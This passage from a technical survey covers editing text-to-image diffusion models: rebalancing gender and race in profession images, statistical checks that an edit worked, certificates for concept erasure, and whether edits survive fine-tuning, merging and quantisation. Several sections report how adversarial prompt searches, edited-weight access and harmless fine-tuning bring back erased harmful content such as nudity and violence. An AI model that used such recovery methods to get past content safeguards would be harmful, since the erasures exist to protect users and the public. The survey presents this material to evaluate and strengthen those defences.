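Freezing a finished profession helps protect it from later edits and avoids generating more test pictures. But UCE preserves concepts only approximately, and the loop does not measure frozen professions again, so later edits can shift these professions unnoticed.

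With 250 images per profession, the average imbalance fell from 0.67 to 0.22 with UCE and to 0.44 with TIME. When Gandikota and colleagues gave TIME a list of concepts to preserve, it reached 0.31, so preservation explains more than half of UCE's lead. Despite the lower average, there were again failures for some professions. The imbalance for developers fell only from 0.90 to 0.51, and for counselors it rose from 0.06, which is almost balanced, to 0.40.

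Gandikota and colleagues attribute TIME's 0.44 to interference between edits, so it corresponds to the 0.48 for editing everything together rather than to Orgad and colleagues' much better 0.28. UCE's 0.22 in one model is a clear improvement by comparison.

The two papers also start from different baselines, 0.57 and 0.67, even though their lists of professions are nearly identical. Bakers had an imbalance of 0.13 in the first paper and 0.81 in the second, while teachers had 0.72 and 0.42. These gaps are too large to be chance, and the most likely cause is the choice of prompts. Orgad and colleagues pooled five wordings, so a surplus of men in paintings of bakers could cancel a surplus of women in images of bakers at work. The second paper's larger sample also lowers the imbalance expected from chance alone to about 0.05. Comparing methods within one of these papers is therefore safer than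 comparing them across the two.

### When one attribute depends on another

Balancing one attribute can unbalance another. Gandikota and colleagues found that 48% of the figures generated for "a black person" were men, compared with 96% for "a native american person". An editor who adds Native American figures to correct a racial imbalance would therefore add mostly men. Adjectives can also change the gender balance. "Person" gave 50% men but "successful person" gave 88%, so a test limited to "person" would have missed the problem.

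In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this effect. They prompted eight models for pictures of a person, first with no description and then with nine adjectives, including "successful", "poor", "aggressive" and "gentle". Their score combines the variety of sex, age and race in the pictures, and is 1 when all groups in all three are equally common. SD-XL had the highest score for neutral prompts, 0.82, and produced nearly equal numbers of women and men. Its score fell to 0.29 for the adjectives that narrowed its output most, while FLUX.1-dev's fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

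The score is lenient, though, since a 75/25 split between the sexes still earns 0.81 on that attribute. It also doesn't cover named occupations, where FLUX does badly. *How Bias Binds* (2025) starts with occupations and adds other words to the prompt, using 200 images for each occupation.

HoloFair retests UCE using a combined score for neutral and difficult prompts. UCE barely changed the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (from 0.655 to 0.651) and raised that of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.521 to 0.577. The retest also counts age and race and uses adjectives instead of jobs, so it does not contradict UCE's result on professions. It suggests that correcting one set of prompts may do little for another.

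The paper's own method, Fair-GRPO, reached 0.788 and 0.677 on the same two models. It trains the model with reinforcement learning. The program generates 20 pictures for each prompt, classifies them, and rewards those that show an under-represented group. Training used only neutral prompts, yet on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the score for difficult adjectives rose from 0.37 to 0.56. The same classifiers supply both the reward and the final score, so part of the gain may come from the model adapting to their mistakes.

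### Changing features instead of weights

*ACE* (2025), a newer closed-form editing method, reports 27% less gender bias on average than the best earlier method in a comparison that included TIME and UCE. But much of the recent work leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal features during generation.

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) corrects gender bias in the text encoder. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into separate features, to find a direction associated with gender, then shifts the token for the job named in the prompt slightly along that direction. The experiments cover Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and SD-XL. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) needs no gender labels. It finds clusters among pictures generated for "a photo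 of a person" and uses them to spread out the results for other prompts, which also reduced gender skew in occupations.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairFlow*, first looked for where bias forms in the newer architecture. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in sex or race and copied image features from one run into the other, one layer at a time. A few layers, including 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, had much more effect than the rest. They also found that, in Stable Diffusion 3, the text vectors for occupations in a neutral prompt moved towards those for the stereotyped version early in generation. These models update the text vectors using the partly generated image, so a slight bias in the image can feed back into the text vectors and grow.

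For each of these layers, FairFlow learns a vector that shifts the image features towards a chosen group, and adds it early in generation. The operator decides how often to apply each group's vector. The choice of group can differ from one picture to the next, which avoids the difficulty of stopping a weight edit halfway.

The test used portraits of people in 100 occupations. The fairness score for sex is 1 − Δ, so higher is better. BiasNeuron, the comparison method that updates weights, identifies the neurons responsible for a bias and fine-tunes them.

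| Model | Method | Sex | Race | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Unedited | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| FLUX.1-dev | BiasNeuron | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FairFlow | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Unedited | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | BiasNeuron | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | FairFlow | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Chen and colleagues generated only six images per prompt. If they scored each occupation separately, as the very low starting values suggest, a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.69 for sex. FairFlow's 0.60 would then be close to the best possible score.

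The choice of layers helped, but less than the theory might suggest. In Stable Diffusion 3, steering at random layers reached 0.43 for sex. Changing only the prompt's embedding can also be quite effective. On FLUX, a method that adds attribute embeddings to it reached 0.49, and *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports much more varied pictures from FLUX for jobs with a severe default bias, such as carpenter and judge. A closed-form edit to FLUX's text layers might therefore work for occupations, although none of these comparisons included such an edit.

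FairFlow adds only 0.06 seconds per picture but, like CARE and DVE, it suits only those who run the model on their own servers.

### What the classifiers measure

All these scores depend on software that assigns each figure to a group. TIME and UCE count only men and women. Both papers acknowledge that this leaves out non-binary people, and warn that giving them a recognisable look could create a new stereotype. A generated figure has no gender identity, so the software can classify it only by appearance.

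The need for a clear label also affects which professions researchers test. Orgad and colleagues dropped "mover" because CLIP could not sort the figures by sex, and "editor" and "accountant" because the model did not draw people. For race, Gandikota and colleagues considered automatic labels too unreliable and judged the results by eye, so they give no numbers to support their claim that UCE improves racial diversity.

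More recent classifiers are better but still make mistakes. On 518 generated portraits, HoloFair's classifiers matched human labels for sex in 98% of cases, age in 95%, race in 92% and all three in 90%. FairFace, an established classifier, matched them for sex in 92% and all three in 78%.

Labeling errors that are equally common for both sexes make a biased model look fairer. If the classifier mislabels 8% of figures, a model that draws only men would appear to draw 8% women, and its measured imbalance would be 0.84 instead of 1. Uneven errors can also skew the correction. If CLIP labels one woman in ten as a man and never makes the opposite mistake, then when UCE's loop reaches its target of 50% women as measured by CLIP, 56% of the figures would actually be women.

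### Which shares to aim for

Whoever applies these methods chooses the target share for each group. UCE accepts any set of shares, and FairFlow's operator chooses how often to apply each vector. In the general form of Fair-GRPO, Chen and colleagues set the reward for a picture of group k to log(N·p_k / N_k), where N is the number of pictures, N_k is the number that show the group, and p_k is its target share. The reward is zero when the group has exactly that share.

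Most of the experiments use equal shares. The argument for equal shares is that pictures influence ideas about who belongs in a job, so a generator should not repeat the present imbalance. Equal shares are easy to define for two groups, but with more groups they depend on the list of categories. Gandikota and colleagues' list for race contains both "American Indian" and "Native American", which usually refer to the same people, so that group would get two fifths of the pictures. With HoloFair's three age groups, equal shares would make a third of the firefighters in the pictures elderly.

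The main alternative is to match the real world. This suits someone who wants pictures to reflect a workforce as it is, but the editor has to choose a country and a year, and the result preserves whatever inequality exists there. The choice of target can also change whether an edit counts as a success. TIME left 92% of nurses female, which is a failure if the target is equal shares. Nursing is a mostly female profession in the United States, so the same result could be nearly right if the target is the real share there.

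Orgad and colleagues describe a third aim, erasing the assumption so that the model makes none. But a picture of a nurse has to show a particular person, whose demographic traits must be chosen somehow. A service could ask the user or choose at random, though a random choice again needs probabilities.

The demographic shares an editor picks should not apply to every prompt. Chen and colleagues recount that Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people after a public backlash over historically inaccurate ones. A correction meant for "a soldier" can be wrong when the prompt names an army and a century, so the system has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Urman and colleagues argue that researchers should work out how a culture should look in generated pictures with the people portrayed, and they decline to prescribe an answer themselves.

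## Verifying that an edit did what was asked

An edit that turns roses blue in the first few pictures may fail with other seeds or also turn poppies blue. Whether a result counts as a failure depends on the intended change, so a test begins by stating precisely what the edit is meant to change.

### Stating the claim

Zhang and colleagues, who developed double projection, define successful erasure in terms of probabilities. Their strictest definition leaves no chance at all that a prompt about the erased concept produces a picture of it. No number of test pictures could confirm that, and the practical version allows a small probability δ:

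P(the picture shows the concept, given prompt c) ≤ δ, for every prompt c about the concept

A second condition covers preservation. Write p₀ for the unedited model's distribution of pictures, p for the edited model's, and D for a measure of how far two distributions differ:

D(p(· | c), p₀(· | c)) ≤ ε, for every prompt c to preserve

Both conditions apply to each prompt separately, which is stricter than averaging across prompts, as most published tables do. If one of ten prompts fails half the time and the others never fail, the average failure rate is only 5%.

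For a new default, the first condition becomes a minimum, so "a vase of roses" should give blue roses with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Unlike a claim about erasure, the claim must also require that "a pack of red roses" still gives red ones. If the aim is a mixture, as with chief executives, the claim must state the target share and how far the result may differ from it.

### The test in order

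1. Write down the claim with its tolerances, for example that at least 90% of the pictures for each related prompt show blue roses.
2. Write the test prompts before computing the edit. They should include related prompts, close neighbours, explicit requests for the old attribute, and scenes that put the edited object next to another one.
3. Run the unedited model on all these prompts, and also on versions that state the wanted attribute ("a vase of blue roses").
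4. Compute the edit and run the edited model on the same prompts with the same seeds.
5. Score every picture with the same judge, and report the results prompt by prompt.
6. Look at a random sample of pictures from each group, along with any that have surprising scores.

An editor who writes the test prompts after seeing some results already knows which ones work, which can bias the test. Using the test prompts to choose λ creates the same problem, so Orgad and colleagues tuned TIME on eight separate edits. Concepts on the preservation list are also a poor test of preservation, because the formula protects them directly. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) therefore recommends also testing concepts that played no part in the edit.

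The two runs in step 3 supply the starting point and the ceiling against which to read the edited model's scores.

Using the same seeds before and after the edit makes the pictures easier to compare, since each pair starts from the same noise. But the editor should choose new seeds for each round of testing. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) reports that whether an erased concept returns depends on the starting noise, so a test with fixed noise can miss failures. Its experiments cover five erasure methods on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, which need only one or a few denoising steps. The effect may be weaker in models that take 50 steps.

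### What the scores miss

As with UCE's 100 erased celebrities, a high erasure rate can come from a model that no longer draws much of anything. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares its own method, CeFlune, with others on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Erasure rate | CLIP-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.2% | 25.8 |
| CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.6 |
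| STEREO | 96.3% | 24.7 |
| SAeUron | 100% | 14.1 |

SAeUron has the highest erasure rate, but its pictures no longer match their prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, ConceptPrune has the highest erasure rate, but its CLIP-Score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, is almost ten points below CeFlune's.

General quality scores detect this kind of collapse but not local damage. In Orgad and colleagues' main test, the FID on ordinary captions improved slightly, although about a fifth of the pictures for neighbouring prompts had changed for the worse.

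The FID summarises the features of a whole set of pictures, and few ordinary captions mention a wolf or a hyena, so damage to pictures of those animals may barely change the score. The test's design also makes damage harder to detect, because each of the 104 edited models supplied at most 289 of the 30,000 pictures. Even a model that produced only noise would have affected less than 1% of the set.

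In a more extreme case from Gu and colleagues' results, EMCID's specificity on CAKE was only 20%, yet its average CLIP-Score on ordinary captions stayed at 0.426 and its FID improved from 33.4 to 32.7.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also argues that the CLIP-Score on ordinary captions mainly reflects whether a model is still usable. It therefore adds a separate measure for related concepts, such as cameras after guns are erased.

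Specificity scores can miss unwanted changes too. CLIP only compares each picture with "A cat" and "A green cat", so a cat that has become a brown dog could pass. LPIPS, which measures the difference between pictures made from the same seed, would detect that change. It would also detect a harmless change of background, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

### Errors of the judge

CLIP's choice between two texts can also produce false successes. Suppose an edit should make "the U.S. president" produce Joe Biden, and the result is a distorted face that resembles nobody. If CLIP rates the face as slightly closer to "Joe Biden" than to "the U.S. president", the edit counts as a success.

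Gu and colleagues require the picture to be close enough to the target in absolute terms. For each test prompt, they give the target text to the unedited model, generate 50 pictures and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their CLIP-Scores. A picture x from the edited model passes if:

CLIPScore(x, target) ≥ μ − 2σ

If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 98% of good pictures pass. On edits to roles, this rule agreed more closely with human labels and with labels from a vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Max, than the two-way choice did. Preparing the thresholds for CAKE's 1,500 test prompts takes about 155 hours of computing, but this only has to be done once.

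The rule works less well for attributes. On TIME's test set, 26% of the unedited model's pictures for the source prompts already passed, compared with about 10% under the two-way choice. This is probably because a picture of red roses matches "a pack of blue roses" in everything except the colour. The two rules produce different errors, so an editor could require a picture to pass both, although Gu and colleagues did not test that combination.

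A newer option is to show the picture to a vision-language model and ask whether the roses are blue. *TILDE* (2026) found that conventional classifiers often mislabelled generated images, while answers from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL agreed better with manual inspection. The paper also reports CLIP-Scores to measure how well the rest of the picture fits the prompt.

For ordinary objects, the choice of model used to check an erasure may matter little. Saha and colleagues scored six erasure methods with CLIP and three vision-language models, and the four scores for each method were within three percentage points of one another. All four models could still share the same errors, and their agreement may not extend to artistic styles, which the vision model used by Kumar and colleagues often failed to recognise.

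An editor can measure a judge's errors by labelling a few hundred random pictures by hand. Let s be the share of truly blue roses that the judge calls blue, and f the share of other roses that it wrongly calls blue. If the judge calls a share q of all the pictures blue, the estimated true share is:

(q − f) / (s − f)

With q = 80%, s = 95% and f = 10%, the estimate is 82%. The hand-labelled sample should include pictures from the edited model, because an edit can produce odd pictures that the judge labels less accurately than normal ones.

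### How many pictures a test needs

Even with a perfect judge, a short test can miss a fault. If a prompt fails in one picture out of ten, a test of 24 pictures will show no failures 8% of the time.

Suppose the true failure rate for a prompt is p and every picture uses an independent seed. The chance that n pictures are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

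p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Pictures, all clean | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first three rows use the numbers of pictures per prompt in Saha and colleagues' test, *TILDE*, and TIME's test, respectively. For n pictures, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is more than a few. One failure raises the number of pictures needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473.

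Testing many prompts together requires more pictures per prompt to reach the same bound. Suppose 100 neighbouring prompts each give 24 clean pictures, and the editor wants all 100 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence. One simple way to do this is to allow each bound a 0.05% chance of being wrong instead of 5%, which raises the bound for each prompt from 11.7% to 27%. Lowering every bound to 1% would take 757 clean pictures per prompt, or more than six days of computing on one graphics card at Gu and colleagues' speed of 7.3 seconds per picture.

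Bounding the average failure rate takes less work than bounding the rate for each prompt. If an editor draws 299 prompts at random from a record of what users typed, generates one picture for each and finds no failures, the failure rate across that record is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This result gives almost no information about any single prompt, and a rare one could still fail every time.

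In both cases the bound applies only to the tested prompts or the collection they came from. A model that produces a thousand clean pictures from "a vase of roses" may still fail on "rosas". Testing new wordings is therefore often more useful than testing more seeds with the same wording. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests each erased concept on 10,000 prompts with varied phrasing and generates 1,000 images for each concept that the edit should preserve.

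When a prompt already fails sometimes before the edit, the comparison needs even more pictures. If a neighbour looks right in 22 of 24 pictures before the edit and 19 of 24 after it, the difference could easily be chance.

### What the formula can guarantee

A closed-form edit comes with guarantees that need no sampling, but they cover only the output of the edited matrix. With exact protection, double projection maps the source embedding to its target and leaves the output for every listed embedding unchanged. The user's wording may still produce an embedding that was not on the list, and the other tokens, the later layers and the seed all influence how the change affects the image. The judge may also mislabel the image.

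If an edit leaves the keys and values of every token unchanged in every layer, for both a prompt and the empty prompt, then all later calculations stay the same. For that prompt, the edited model will produce the same picture as the original from any given seed, apart from rounding.

EmbEdit leaves the model's output exactly unchanged for every prompt that lacks the edited token. This is harder to guarantee when editing the key and value matrices, because the edit has to preserve the keys and values for all 77 embeddings in a full prompt. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so preserving about ten prompts could leave no direction free to edit.

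No similar argument proves that the wanted attribute will appear. The edit is meant to reproduce the destination prompt's output, and even explicit prompts failed in about 2% of pictures in TIME's test.

### A certificate for erasure

The formula cannot establish what a model will generate, so some researchers combine sampling with a proof about the sampling error. The Munich Center for Machine Learning's *From Concepts to Certificates* (2026) announces a lecture there on this subject by Francesco Leofante of Imperial College London. Leofante proposes to extract what a model has learned, use it to guide an edit, then verify that the edit holds.

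*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) provides the certificate for the last stage. It is motivated by a weakness in the usual robustness test, in which a program searches for prompts that bring an erased concept back. The success rate depends on how long the search runs. The paper tests versions of SD-Turbo from which three methods had removed sexual content. When the search budget grew from 100 to 10,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 0% to 8% for ESD, 60% for TraSCE and 65% for UCE. It had not levelled off for any of the three.

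The certificate instead puts an upper bound on the probability that the concept appears when the input comes from a defined region around known prompts:

1. Take 600 prompts about the concept and find a direction in embedding space that separates such prompts from neutral ones.
2. Move each prompt's embedding along this direction by random distances, giving about 138,000 embeddings in total.
3. Have one classifier check whether each embedding still expresses the concept. Let a be the share that it does not confirm.
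4. Generate about 12,000 pictures from confirmed embeddings and have a second classifier look for the concept. Let b be the share in which it finds it.
5. Estimate the two classifiers' error rates, e₁ and e₂, on labelled examples.

The upper bound is:

B = a + b + e₁ + e₂ + sampling margins

Adding a is a precaution, since it treats every unconfirmed embedding as if it had produced the concept. The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the true rate from exceeding the measured one by more than ε, except with probability δ, a test needs this many samples:

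n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.015 and δ = 0.004, n is 12,270. The certificate uses four such estimates, whose δ values add up to 0.01, so the bound holds with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality works for any failure rate but is loose when failures are rare. With 299 clean pictures, it gives an upper bound of 7.1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, while the exact formula above gives 1%.

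Mansi and colleagues work through an example with unedited SDXL-Turbo and violent content:

| Part of the bound | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Embeddings not confirmed | 26.8% |
| Pictures judged violent | 15.8% |
| Errors of the embedding classifier | 13.4% |
| Errors of the picture classifier | 13.7% |
| Sampling margins | 4.0% |
| Total | 73.7% |

Only about a fifth of the total comes from pictures the classifier judged violent. Better classifiers would lower the bound without any change to the model.

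The certificate limits only an average over the regions around 600 particular prompts, so one embedding inside a region could still produce the concept every time. The guarantee also depends on the classifiers making no more errors on the edited model's pictures than on the labelled examples.

In 4 of 36 comparisons, the searches for harmful wordings succeeded at a rate above the certified bound. For example, after MACE had removed artistic styles from SD-Turbo, one search succeeded 50% of the time, against a bound of 43%. Mansi and colleagues attribute the four results to nearly meaningless strings of words that lie outside the certified region. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, but a person trying to recover a concept has no reason to avoid such strings.

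Some of the published bounds are hard to reconcile with the formula. The bound for UCE and artistic styles on SD-Turbo is 5.1%. The sampling margins alone account for 4 points, and the two classifiers' reported accuracies on this model, 94% and 93%, imply about 13 more, so the total should be at least 17%. Unless the classifiers were far more accurate for these styles than reported for the model, the low bounds leave out part of the uncertainty and are not safe to use as guarantees.

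The certificate does not cover preservation, so a model that generates only noise could do well on the picture stage. For a changed default, an editor can get a simpler bound by sampling prompts at random from a defined collection, counting failures and allowing for the judge's errors.

### Side effects in broad benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test for more kinds of failure than most people editing a model would think to check. Saha and colleagues' test covers 20,224 pictures per model. After an erasure, prompts for the target and its variants, such as "small red car", still produced the target in 23% to 35% of pictures. RECE erased the most but preserved other concepts less well than UCE.

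Saha and colleagues also compared two ways of erasing an object's variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Removing the variants one after another suppressed couches better than removing them all in a single calculation. This comparison measures how thoroughly the target disappears, whereas the earlier advice to recompute all edits together from the original weights is based on how well everything else survives, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The effects of repeated edits add up, which causes more damage and may also explain why they erase more.

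*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) examines how erasing a concept affects similar ones. After erasing koalas, models had trouble with tree kangaroos, and erasing one artistic style affected related styles. Most of the methods tested lowered accuracy on similar concepts.

Other benchmarks test whether an erased concept can return. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object. With ordinary prompts, the unedited model drew the object in 96% of pictures, and UCE reduced this to 18.5%. Deliberately optimised prompts raised the UCE rate to 37%. When the testers had the edited weights and used inputs other than text, erased objects returned in more than 90% of pictures in the worst cases. Weng and colleagues conclude that the methods break the link between text and image without removing the model's ability to draw the object.

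If an erasure is meant to keep a model from producing harmful material and the model can still produce it, that is a serious failure. But an edit that only changes a default should leave the model able to produce what it did before. An editor should therefore choose tests that fit the claim, not simply the strictest ones available.

Results are still hard to compare across papers because they use different prompts, judges and settings. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a software library that runs 12 erasure methods through the same nine measures, with a public leaderboard for nudity removal. The measures cover erasure, resistance to prompts found by searching for ways around it, picture quality and the preservation of other concepts. But the built-in methods run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a close variant, so the leaderboard does not show how they would rank on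 FLUX.

All these benchmarks test erasure, and TIMED is still the main test of edits to defaults, but some of their prompts are easy to adapt. Saha and colleagues' prompts with two objects would show whether the blue of the roses spreads to the vase, and their prompts with several attributes whether "large red roses" stay red.

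## Whether an edit lasts after release

People who download an edited model often change it again, usually without knowing about the edit. They may train it on photographs of their dog, blend it with another model, or compress it to fit on a graphics card with less memory. Whether the edit survives depends partly on whether it redirected a prompt or removed an ability.

### Redirecting and removing

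TIME and UCE change only the key and value matrices. Using such an edit to erase Van Gogh's style redirects prompts with his name to an ordinary painting, but leaves intact the layers that can produce swirling brushstrokes. Trained erasure can alter any layer, so only experiments can show whether it has removed the style or just redirected the prompt.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call these two possibilities guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. With avoidance, the model can still generate the concept, but the edit steers it away from doing so. With removal, the concept becomes unlikely whatever the input, and a prompt for it produces the nearest thing the model can still generate.

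Ordinary prompts hardly distinguish the two. Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. A classifier still recognised the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures after UCE and 0.6% after gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the concept. They therefore added tests that search for other inputs, supply part of a picture as context, or add noise during generation. They also tracked what some of the models drew as the erasure grew stronger.

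UCE and ESD let the concept return in all three kinds of probe, as expected from avoidance. Gradient ascent mostly did not, and its replacement pictures settled on one neighbouring concept. It also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in only 52% of its pictures, compared with 75% for UCE. Some methods, such as STEREO, fit neither description. It resisted the searches for other inputs but could still finish a picture of the erased concept that the original model had begun.

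### Fine-tuning after an erasure

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether harmless fine-tuning brings erased concepts back. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In another task, they erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on pictures of other things, such as trout and bees. The table shows how often software still recognised the erased concepts.

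| Method | Type | Celebrities: before | Celebrities: after | Objects: before | Objects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MACE | Both | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| ESD | Trained | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | Trained | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | Trained | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |

Two other trained methods ended at 89% or higher on both tasks. UCE held up best, even though it had a harder test in which fine-tuning adjusted every weight. The other models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two small trained matrices. When UCE was also fine-tuned with LoRA, it showed no return.

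After UCE erased 100 celebrities, their faces may have stayed erased partly because the erasures damaged the model. In Li and colleagues' test of SPEED, a model with that many UCE erasures could hardly follow a caption. But the erased faces also did not return when Suriyakumar and colleagues erased only five or ten celebrities, which damages the model much less.

The arithmetic of training suggests a better explanation. For a caption token with embedding x, a plain training step changes a value matrix by gxᵀ, where the vector g depends on the error in the picture. This changes the output for an erased name with embedding c by g(x·c). Captions about other people therefore affect that output only to the extent that their token embeddings overlap with c, and nothing in g directs the change toward restoring the missing face.

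Erasures in the image layers lack this protection, because those layers process every picture, whatever its caption. Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a matrix W predicts the noise ε from a noisy picture:

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture and α_t sets how much of it remains. If an erasure makes W output nothing in certain directions, the training gradient in each of them still has size 2√(1 − α_t), whatever the fine-tuning pictures show, because the noise extends in every direction and the loss penalises the model for not predicting it. Training therefore starts to restore W's output in the erased directions. Their main theorem multiplies this gradient size by a measure of overlap between the fine-tuning data and the erased concept. As they define it, that measure is zero in all but trivial cases, so the intermediate result about gradient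 size is more informative than the theorem.

An erased concept can also return in response to unrelated prompts. In one example, a fine-tuned model generated a car when prompted for an aeroplane, although the concept "car" had been erased. UCE also had this problem on at least one task.

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) compared two versions of ESD, and their results fit the same explanation. They checked each model at ten points during fine-tuning on other concepts, and counted an erased concept as back when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and its CLIP-Score had nearly recovered. In the version that changed only cross-attention, Van Gogh's style never returned, and golf balls returned at the fifth check. In the version that changed the other layers instead, the style returned at the seventh check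 and golf balls at the second.

UCE's erasure of Van Gogh also lasted. UCE had trouble erasing golf balls, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' test. Here 80% were still recognised before any fine-tuning, so there was no successful erasure to preserve.

A newer test uses fine-tuning data that is less related to the erased concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns and then fine-tuned the model on four photographs of a particular dog. On their basic measure of how often guns still appeared, the rate for ESD rose from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth and to 6% after LoRA. The rate for UCE rose from 8% to 10% in both cases, and to 14% after Custom Diffusion, which trains a smaller part of the model. The scores move in steps of two points, so each of UCE's two-point increases may come from a single picture.

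Li and colleagues try to make trained erasure last by leaving 30 attention heads unchanged, chosen because fine-tuning barely alters them. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, guns returned in 34% of cases without this protection and 6% with it. But protecting 30 random heads gave 4%, so choosing the heads brought no benefit on this measure. The chosen heads did better than random ones only against prompts found by automated search.

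UCE is less durable with broad concepts. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, people judged pictures from 50 prompts for violence, nudity and similar content. On Stable Diffusion, UCE reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 10 to 2, but the number rose to 11 after LoRA fine-tuning and 8 after full fine-tuning. On FLUX, it fell from 11 to 3 and rose to 7 after fine-tuning. Part of the increase on Stable Diffusion may come from its safety filter, which blacked out seven of the edited model's pictures before fine-tuning but none after full fine-tuning.

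### Fine-tuning after a changed default

The same paper also tests edits to defaults. It used UCE to balance the numbers of men and women in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of six professions, then fine-tuned the model either on 1,220 captioned anime pictures or, with DreamBooth, on a few photographs of an object or pet. The table gives the imbalance between the sexes, where 0 means equal numbers. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

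| | CEO | Teacher | Farmer | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Edited with UCE | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Edited, then DreamBooth | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that edits generally fail to persist. Every average after fine-tuning is closer to the edited model's than to the unedited model's, and after LoRA the balance is better than before. The paper counts a change in either direction as damage, and its largest "degradation", the move from 0.53 to 0.24 for teachers, is an improvement. Full fine-tuning undid about half of the correction for chief executives and farmers, which is the clearest sign of loss, but a change of 0.2 can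 easily be chance with the 30 pictures per profession that the paper describes.

ReFACT's edits to appearances and roles, such as changing which brand of boots the model draws, also largely survived fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their efficacy was 82% to 84% after LoRA and 75% to 82% after DoRA. This was a demanding test because LoRA and DoRA trained only the text encoder, which ReFACT edits. They did not change the matrices that UCE edits. The paper recommends UCE for edits that need to last, but it did not test UCE and ReFACT on the same task.

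### Merging, compression and distillation

Research on the durability of image edits has concentrated on fine-tuning, but simple arithmetic gives a first estimate for merging. People usually merge two models by averaging their weights. Suppose one model has the edited matrix W′, the other still has W, and the unedited model gets a share a. For an embedding c, the merged matrix produces:

(1 − a)W′c + aWc = Wc + (1 − a)(W′c − Wc)

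The edit keeps a fraction 1 − a of its strength. In the toy edit with λ = 0.1, an equal blend lowers the blueness of the roses from 0.91 to 0.45, just below the threshold of 0.5 at which petals look blue. By contrast, loading a LoRA trained on the original model into the edited model gives W′ + BA, so the edit stays at full strength and the adapter's own effect on roses is added to it.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. *RAZOR* (2026) measured its effect on unlearning in CLIP models, which do not generate images. Results were worse at 8 bits and worst at 4 bits. The decline was larger for methods that updated the whole model than for those that changed selected layers, which is mildly encouraging for small edits.

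With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If these are 0.013 apart and an edit moves a weight by 0.003, the weight usually rounds to the same value as it did before the edit. But if the weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, about a quarter of those moved this far will round to the next value, a jump of the full 0.013. Rounding therefore roughly preserves the average change across the weights and mainly adds noise. The noise should matter least for an edit well past its threshold, such as a strong change of colour, and most for a partial edit that balances men and women.

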